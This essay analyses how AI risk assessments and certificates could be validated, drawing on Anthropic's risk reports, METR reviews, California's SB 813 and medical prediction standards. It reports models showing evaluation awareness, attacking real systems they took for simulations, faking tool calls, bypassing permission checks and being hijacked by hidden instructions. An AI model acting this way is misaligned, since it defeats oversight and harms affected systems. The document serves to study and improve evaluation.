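Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about its models. Neither rating comes with a probability or a time period, so years without a catastrophe would be consistent with both. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT were specific enough to check, and the one for calculator hacking was wrong.

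The reasoning behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. The third is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
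- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- The particular training of these models is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

This is more open than a bare verdict because a critic can challenge each claim separately. But concluding "very unlikely" from these four claims takes judgment, and the result depends on numbers that the claims don't include. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% before the alignment assessment, and a sound model has a 90% chance of passing. If a misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing, a pass lowers the chance of hidden misalignment to about 8%. If it has an 80% chance of passing, a pass lowers it only to about 18%.

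A misaligned model might pass because it recognizes the test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. The problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness had shaped something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

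cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. If the model behaved perfectly in that 43% and as usual in the rest, its normal rate of misbehavior would be about 1.75 times the rate in the audit. If awareness made it behave worse, as happened when Claude models attacked real systems they took for simulations, the audit would exaggerate the problem.

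### Tests with fixed marks

Some of the capability tests in the September card have fixed thresholds. Anthropic ran several of them on a version of the model with less safety training, to measure what the model could do if it did not refuse.

| Test | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
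| Designing DNA that evades screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | One pathogen |
| Running two simulated influence campaigns | A range linked to a "Tier 2" risk of manipulation | 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range |

The first two results were above their thresholds, and Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons. This conclusion changed little, because the company had already applied safeguards to earlier models as if they had that ability.

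The manipulation score fell within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model had scored close to the test's maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold, and its targets were simulated users, who might be easier or harder to influence than people. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but Anthropic knew before running it that the targets were simulated. If a high score on such a test can't show that a model has reached the threshold, the company could have said so before it got a high score. The decision resembles an override of a violence-risk instrument, although most such overrides raise the risk rating.

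Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes" when it decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low. But he wants to know what result on the biology tests would have crossed the threshold.

A number alone may not settle such disputes. In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had also not crossed the threshold. When an estimate's range includes values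 on both sides of the threshold, someone still has to decide what to do, unless the rule also covers uncertain results.

### What outside reviewers examine

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also hires outsiders to test its models and review its arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers had an unredacted copy of that report and other materials. They judged whether Anthropic had provided enough information and reasoned rigorously, and found the evidence generally clear.

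The review of the August report drew on less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. Still, if a developer can veto a review, readers can't tell how many unfavorable ones it has blocked. METR expects different terms in future.

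The Norwegian research institute Simula also examined system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the aim was to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to evaluate the models. Reviews like these can find gaps in a developer's argument, but reviewers would also need records of what the models did after release to check whether the developer's predictions are accurate.

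### What California requires of assessors

California has begun to regulate the assessors themselves. Its law SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how to select these organizations and when to suspend them. At a minimum, it must consider four things about an applicant:

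- whether it assesses the risks of AI systems and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessments;
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- whether it manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

None of the four criteria requires evidence that the applicant's methods predict how AI systems behave. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, but they don't have to show that a system that does well on them is less likely to cause harm. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law ensures that assessors use "credible methodologies". The enacted text does not contain the word "credible" or instructions for how the agency should judge a method. The four criteria are a minimum, so the agency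 could add a requirement for predictive evidence.

The law lets a company pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, though the assessor may still hope for repeat business. The same hope may have helped shift the forensic experts' scores toward the side that hired them.

Each year, each organization must give the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, along with any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It does not have to report how the systems it assessed later behaved. The agency must consider several grounds for suspension, including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. A record of wrong predictions is not listed, although it might count as conduct that calls an assessor's competence into question.

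Earlier drafts went further. In one version summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The private bodies would also have reported every year on whether existing evaluations and safeguards were adequate to deal with "observed and potential risks". That report would have come closer than anything in the final law to a check on whether the methods work.

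The final law is voluntary for developers and gives an audit much less legal weight than the draft did. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. That is a better rule than the draft's presumption, given how little anyone knows about the accuracy of these audits. But it leaves the two sides to argue over an audit's value, just as the Supreme Court left them to argue over psychiatrists' predictions in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, and the jury will have no error rate to consider unless someone has measured how often such audits are wrong.

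### The case for expert judgment

SB 813 relies on expertise partly because there is little else to rely on. Catastrophic misbehavior by AI systems has not happened, so there are no recorded cases from which to derive a formula for predicting it.

Experts can also notice failures that no test covers, as METR's investigators did when they found faked tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in the British government's test, Anthropic studied the main transcript in depth and then the eight others in which the model had overstepped. Developers can turn such discoveries into tests. Mowshowitz's list of the Mythos 5.2 card's contents includes a test of whether the model will publish harmful material in public collections of software packages, but the September card's contents list no separate test for this.

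Another reason to have someone read the transcripts is to judge motive and context. Two models may run the same command to bypass a broken permission check, one to finish a task and the other to escape monitoring, but they need different remedies. Psychiatrists who prefer structured judgment to scores make a similar argument about patients.

But the lack of outcomes is a problem for experts too, because someone who rates the risk of catastrophe as "very low" gets almost no feedback. Anthropic's experts changed their rating quickly when the incidents came to light, though it took several real attacks. A formula with no item for such incidents could not have produced that change.

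### The case for instruments

Different experts can reach very different conclusions about the same model. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, chemistry experts rated how much help it would give someone developing a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. They may have asked it for different things, but whether a model is certified could easily depend on which of them a company hired. The choice of expert would matter less with a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules.

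Fixed rules also make it easier to hold a developer to account. A company that has spent heavily on a model and faces competitors about to release theirs has a strong reason to interpret doubtful results generously. Publishing a cutoff score in advance doesn't remove this incentive, but it lets outsiders see when the company makes an exception. Outsiders can question Anthropic's decision about the manipulation test because the company had linked a range of scores to the threshold. They can't question the alignment audit in the same way, because its summary only compares the model with earlier ones. Caban's proposed minimum levels of agreement between graders follow the same approach as published cutoffs.

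Existing tests are a weak foundation for certification laws, because small changes to a test can alter its results, and a law that names a particular test can soon go out of date. Anthropic recently updated its test of virology questions with images. Under the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, but with a pass mark of 0.57, only Opus 5 would have passed the old version and only Mythos 5 the new one. The company also plans to drop its DNA screening test, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work.

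Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. In one test on coding tasks, run without the extra safeguards against such attacks, hidden instructions hijacked Fable 5.1 in 9% of attempts. When the testing company Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for the same tasks, 57% of attempts succeeded. All of those successes came when other safeguards had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A certificate for Fable 5.1 would therefore have to cover the whole product, including the older model that sometimes answers in its place.

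Developers can also change the thresholds used to assess them. Anthropic lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. Some revisions are necessary as people learn more about the risks, but an instrument protects against commercial pressure only if the company under assessment can't rewrite it when a result is inconvenient.

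### Rating fixed items before deciding

Structured professional judgment falls between clinical and actuarial prediction, and Anthropic's tests with biology and chemistry experts already resemble it. The experts used written definitions for each score to rate how much the model helped and how feasible the resulting plan was. The company then weighed these ratings alongside automated test results to reach its own conclusion.

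Evaluators could read alignment transcripts in the same way. They might first record whether the system went beyond its instructions, whether it concealed anything, and whether the harm could be undone. They would then rate the overall risk, and could describe anything the list had missed. An evaluator who found a new kind of deception could still act on it, and another evaluator could see where the two disagreed.

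In studies of violence, final ratings made this way seem to predict about as well as actuarial scores, but assessors who replaced a calculated result with their own judgment usually made the prediction worse. Nobody knows which pattern AI evaluators would follow. If evaluators recorded the item ratings and the final judgment separately, researchers could later compare both with how the systems behaved.

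## Requirements for a validated instrument of AI trustworthiness

Researchers can make that comparison only if evaluators prepare for it before anyone knows the outcomes. Specialists in psychological testing and medical prediction have written standards for this kind of preparation. The oldest date from 1954, the year of Meehl's book. Their current version is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of the American Psychological Association and two organizations that specialize in educational research and measurement.

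Medicine has two newer checklists for prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about a model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging how well researchers built and tested one. The "AI" in these names refers to machine-learning models that predict patients' health, so neither checklist was designed for predicting what an AI system will do. Most of the items still apply, because both tasks involve checking a prediction against what happened.

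### The outcome, the time span and the conditions of use

A certificate that a system is "trustworthy" can be checked only if it names a behavior, a period and a setting. Otherwise, it doesn't specify what would count as failure. According to the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015), the 1999 edition of the testing standards emphasized that validity depends on how people interpret and use the scores, and is not a property of the test itself. *A validity-driven approach to the understanding of the personal and societal burden*, a study of back pain, reproduces one of the standards, which requires test developers to explain how people should interpret the scores and which population the test suits.

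Suppose a developer wants a certificate for a new chat assistant. Earlier versions sometimes claimed to be still working on a request in the background when they had stopped. The certifier counts each reply that makes this false claim as one incident. The limit is 20 incidents per 100,000 replies, in text conversations without attached files, during the first three months after release.

The conditions of use have to include the software around the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two medical services that use the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The services behave differently, but testing the model alone can't reveal the difference.

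A certifier can test a definition by trying to write down, before release, a result that would prove the certificate wrong. Vague definitions fail this test, and some precise ones are too easy to satisfy. The assistant could avoid false claims by declining every long task, so the certificate also needs a limit on needless refusals. The statistical model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use allows for this, because a system does well only if its tendency lies within a certain band. For example, a reckless system and one that avoids every risk both make poor choices.

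### Items, scoring manual and combining rule

Evaluators who choose items or scoring rules after seeing the outcomes may fit the instrument to chance patterns in the data. Before release, they should register the model version, the conversation sampling method, the grader's instructions, the formula and the cutoff. TRIPOD+AI includes items on the study protocol, its registration, and reporting the full prediction model in enough detail for others to calculate its predictions. The registration is detailed enough if an outside team can run the registered version on the same data and get the same forecast.

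The rule for combining results also matters. Suppose an instrument covers 20 behaviors, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If one failure is enough to deny a certificate and the false alarms are independent, 64% of the systems that are within every limit would be denied one. Averaging the results would avoid this, but good results on minor faults could then offset a bad result on a serious fault.

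Evaluators most often break this requirement by making a well-meant improvement after registration, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

### Agreement between raters

If raters disagree about what counts as an incident, the measured rate depends on who does the rating. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

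Disagreement in the international testing exercise was 23%, compared with about 48% expected by chance, which gives an alpha of about 0.52. That is well below the 0.80 that Caban proposes for release decisions.

Raters agree more easily on plain facts than on judgments. Caban and three language models separately coded the same 55 papers on AI evaluation. They agreed well on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected measure of agreement (alpha = 0.83). They agreed less on whether papers used a suitable measure, with one rater faulting 61% of them and another 84%.

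When the behavior is rare, the percentage of turns on which a grader agrees with a human rater is a useless measure of accuracy. If 18 of 200,000 turns contain an incident, a grader that flags nothing will agree with a perfect rater on 99.99% of turns. Evaluators can instead hide known incidents among the turns and have people check every flag. If the grader finds 90 of 100 hidden incidents, and people confirm 18 of its other flags, evaluators can estimate that there were about 20 real incidents.

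Good scoring can't make up for unrealistic tasks or unrealistic simulated users. Caban proposes estimating an evaluation's overall validity by multiplying the validity of its tasks, simulated users and scoring. An evaluation that loses 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid information at these stages keeps only 42%. Caban presents this as a rough model and could not measure the scoring factor for any of the benchmarks examined.

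### Baselines to beat

An instrument is worth using only if it predicts better than simpler methods. The simplest is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one, and OpenAI's simulation did not predict better than that overall. The study did not include an expert panel, so it could not test the central question of whether clinical or mechanical prediction is more accurate.

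Researchers could easily run a fair contest between the instrument and human experts. They could give ten experts the previous model's rates, a description of what had changed and a sample of the new model's transcripts. Before release, each expert would predict the new model's rate of each behavior, and researchers would score the experts' average predictions the same way as the instrument's forecasts. The experts should see the previous rates because clinicians come closer to the accuracy of formulas when they know the base rate.

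The instrument meets this requirement if its advantage holds over several releases and is too large to be due to chance. One release is not enough, since two categories largely determined OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4. Developers can make an instrument look good by comparing it with a weak method or with experts who had less information. If the panel predicts better than the instrument in a fair comparison, the certifier should use the panel's numbers.

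### Independent and blind measurement of outcomes

A rater who knows that the forecast was 9 incidents per 100,000 may hesitate to count a doubtful case that would push the rate above that figure. PROBAST+AI includes two questions about this problem, one on whether researchers assessed the outcomes without knowing the predictors and one on whether they assessed the predictors without knowing the outcomes.

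For the assistant, someone other than the developer could mix real and simulated turns in random order, remove anything that shows which are real, and give them to raters who don't know the forecast. To test the blinding, the certifier can ask the raters to guess which turns are real, and they should do no better than chance.

Blinding can't correct mistakes that the same grader makes in both the forecast and the outcome, so people or an unrelated grader should check a sample of the outcomes. The developer should also record any filters it adds after release, since they could prevent predicted incidents. TRIPOD+AI has a similar item on treatments that patients received.

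### Discrimination, calibration and errors at the cutoff

Researchers need to report discrimination (how well the instrument ranks systems), calibration, and how often the instrument wrongly flags or clears a case. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 show what such a report could look like. If the limit of 20 per 100,000 had applied to each of their 20 categories, ten would have exceeded it in real use.

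| Method | Flagged, of the 10 that exceeded the limit | Flagged, of the 10 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 7 | 1 |
| Previous model's rate | 7 | 2 |

The simulation cleared 12 categories, and three of them exceeded the limit. The two methods differ by only one false alarm, far too little to show that either is better. All these categories also come from one model, so the table doesn't show how well the simulation separates safe models from unsafe ones.

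Missing calibration was a main reason that *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* gave studies poor ratings. That review used an older version of PROBAST and a strict rule that one bad answer was enough to rate a study at high risk of bias. PROBAST+AI leaves the final rating to the assessor, so it is a form of structured professional judgment.

Wrongly refused certificates are harder to count, because withheld systems have no record of real use. A small, closely monitored release could provide part of that record when the behavior in question is not too dangerous.

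### Other developers' models

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people can mistake "validated" for official approval, even though many validated models predict poorly. An AI instrument could fit only the typical behavior of one company's models, the software they run on or the kinds of people who use them.

To meet this requirement, a second developer would run the unchanged instrument on its own model, register the forecasts, and let outsiders count the incidents after release. Researchers should report each developer's results separately, because a good average could hide a failure at one company. Testing several models from the same company is not enough, because they are not independent cases.

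### A cutoff based on the cost of each error

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* points out that discrimination and calibration alone don't show whether a prediction leads to better decisions. That also depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general:

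cutoff = 1 ÷ (1 + how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm)

A miss that is 19 times worse gives a cutoff of 5%, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes. The same reasoning provides a score for a whole test, called its net benefit:

net benefit = (correct flags ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × cutoff ÷ (1 − cutoff)

The hospital test in the earlier example correctly flagged 70 of 1,000 people and wrongly flagged 270. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10% and the net benefit is 0.07 − 0.27 ÷ 9, or 0.04. This is as good as catching 40 violent people per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging everyone or flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero at that cutoff. But the test is useful only if a miss is between about 4 and 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital would do better to flag nobody below that range and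 everybody above it.

A certifier has to compare the harm of approving a system that would exceed the limit with the harm of holding back one that would not. If the first error is nine times worse than the second, the certifier should refuse approval whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 10%. This ratio is a value judgment, so a regulator should set it and explain it publicly. A developer that sets the cutoff after seeing the scores can pick one that its system passes.

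### Recorded and scored overrides

Evaluators need a way to act on a fact that the instrument leaves out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. But overrides of violence-risk instruments have usually made predictions worse, so evaluators shouldn't assume that overriding an AI instrument will help. Whenever they depart from the instrument, they should record its result, their own and the reason for the difference before they know the outcome.

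Researchers can then score both predictions for the systems on which the predictions differ. Evaluators could avoid this check by calling an unwelcome result "inconclusive", as Anthropic did with its manipulation test. The manual should therefore state in advance what makes a result inconclusive and whether the certificate is then refused or delayed.

### Protection against training on the test

Moons and colleagues call it data leakage when information from a model's development gets into its evaluation and makes the results look too good. The same problem occurs when an AI system has learned the test. One check is to write 1,000 similar prompts, publish half and keep the rest secret. If a later model fails 1% of the public prompts and 5% of the secret ones, it has probably learned the public prompts.

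Replaying recent conversations makes it harder to prepare for the test, but the model may still have trained on them. This is more likely if they come from users who allow training on their data, as OpenAI's do. A certifier would need proof that the developer had kept the sampled conversations out of training. The developer also should not train the model against the certifier's grader, since the model could learn to hide what the grader looks for.

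Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the instrument. The publisher's summary of the *Standards for educational and psychological testing* mentions the same tension between proprietary scoring algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them. A certifier could publish the scoring rules and old prompts, and show the current prompts only to an independent auditor.

### Checks for evaluation awareness

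Evaluators can compare how often a system shows signs of evaluation awareness in the test and in real use. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In conventional tests, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 76% across groups of tests.

A model may not write down any suspicion that it is being tested, so evaluators should also ask it directly whether conversations are tests, as Williams and colleagues did. An instrument fails this requirement if its designers check only that the tests look realistic to people, or if they measure the model's awareness of being tested but don't estimate how that awareness changes the results.

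### A route for new failures

No fixed list covers everything a system might do. Evaluators should have time to read transcripts without a checklist, users need somewhere to report incidents, and someone needs the authority to suspend a certificate over an unlisted behavior. Evaluators can then define the new behavior and add it to the next version of the instrument, while leaving the registered forecasts unchanged.

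An automated audit can help, but it may miss rare new behaviors. OpenAI's audit of 700,000 turns had a calculated threshold for reliable detection of about 3 occurrences per 100,000 turns. By the same calculation, an audit of 200,000 turns could reliably detect only new behaviors that occur in at least 10 of every 100,000. The certifier could test this sensitivity by planting a strange behavior in some transcripts without telling the auditors what it was.

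### Expiry and revalidation

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that one successful test can't establish that a model will keep working, because patients and measurement methods differ from place to place and change over time. A validation should therefore have an expiry date. AI systems can change faster, because a developer can replace the model, connect a new tool or rewrite the system's standing instructions overnight.

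A certificate should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer makes a change that appears on a list agreed in advance. Without such a list, the developer can call every update minor. After a change, evaluators can keep the definition and the limit, but they need to rerun the simulation and check its new forecasts against real use. If real rates are consistently higher than the forecasts, evaluators can recalibrate the formula and test the new version on later releases.

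Certifiers also need to know whether the system in use is still the one they tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a check that compares a service's answers to selected questions with stored answers from the original model. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they first measured how much its answers normally vary. The check is designed to detect a swapped model, but it would not reveal that the same model now had a payment tool or a different kind of user.

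### A worked certificate

Suppose the evaluators of the chat assistant use OpenAI's method and rely on its record with GPT-5.4. They use the new version to replay 200,000 recent conversations and find 18 false claims of background work, a rate of 9 per 100,000 turns. The 95% interval is about 5 to 14, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a result below the limit of 20. The greater danger is that the simulation differs from real use.

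| Real rate compared with the forecast | If the simulated rate is 9 | If it is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9 | 14 |
| 1.5 times as high | 13.5 | 21 |
| 2.2 times as high | 20 | 31 |
| 21 times as high | 189 | 294 |

OpenAI's forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the simulated rate of 9 is right, an underestimate of that size still leaves the assistant within the limit. If the simulated rate is instead at the top of the interval, the same error puts the assistant slightly over. Combining the top of the interval with that error is somewhat pessimistic, because OpenAI's measured errors already include some chance variation. An underestimate by a factor of 21, like the one for calculator hacking, would raise the rate from 9 to near 190, more than nine times the limit.

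The assistant will exceed the limit only if the forecast is too low by a factor of more than about 2.2. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than that. If the new forecast is no better, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 25%. A certifier who considers a wrong approval nine times as bad as a wrong refusal has a cutoff of 10% and should not give full approval. One who considers it twice as bad has a cutoff of 33% and could approve the assistant. The 25% is uncertain, since five out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%, even if the 20 errors are independent.

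The certifier could instead approve a limited release with early checks. If the real rate were 190, the first 10,000 real turns would contain about 19 incidents instead of the expected one, so a huge error would be obvious almost immediately. A smaller error takes more data to detect. A system exactly at the limit would produce an average of 40 incidents in 200,000 turns, and would produce 29 or fewer less than 5% of the time. The certificate could then read:

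> **Provisional certificate for version 3 of the assistant.** This certificate covers only false claims of background work in text conversations without attached files. We expect about 9 such claims per 100,000 turns, and the limit is 20. Five of 20 earlier forecasts by this method, all for one model from another company, were so low that the same error here would put this system over the limit. The certificate expires after three months, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its tools or its standing instructions, or if raters find more than 29 such claims in a random sample of 200,000 real turns.

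The rule is cautious enough that the assistant would lose the certificate about three times in ten even if its real rate were 13.5, which is within the limit. A larger sample would make this less likely. The evaluators could also require a lower simulated rate before release. With at most 11 incidents in 200,000 turns, the assistant would have stayed within the limit after any of the 20 errors except the one for calculator hacking.

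### Which requirements evaluators can meet now

The answer depends on how common the behavior is and whether anyone can observe it after release.

| Requirement | Common faults in chat | Agents' conduct in long tasks | Rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, fixed rules, cost-based cutoff, recorded overrides, expiry | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without proof of accuracy |
| Rater agreement | Yes, for plain facts | Partly | Only on staged cases |
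| Comparison with baselines | Yes | In monitored use | No |
| Independent, blind outcomes | With the developer's cooperation | With the developer's cooperation | No |
| Calibration and errors at the cutoff | For OpenAI's models | Early evidence from OpenAI | No |
| Tests on other developers' models | Only if they share real rates | Only if they share real rates | No |
| Protection against training on the test | Partly | Partly | Partly |
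| Checks for evaluation awareness | Yes, with replayed conversations | Partly | Only on staged cases |
| Route for new failures | Yes, for fairly common ones | Partly | After a warning incident |

A developer that monitors its product could, within a few releases, meet most of the requirements for common chat faults such as invented facts, harassment and lies about using tools. The main obstacle is that outsiders lack access to real conversations. Some milder traits are also measurable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. But nobody has shown that such results extend to sabotage or deception in real use.

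Evaluators of agents that edit files and run commands can already define and count specific acts, such as deleting a file without permission. They can also compare forecasts of those acts with what the agents do in monitored use inside a company. They have much less evidence about what happens when customers give the same agents different tools.

For rare catastrophes, evaluators can write clear definitions and fix the rules in advance, but they can't measure how accurate their predictions are. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the certifier should refuse approval whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about one in a million. No existing record of AI systems could show that the probability is that low.
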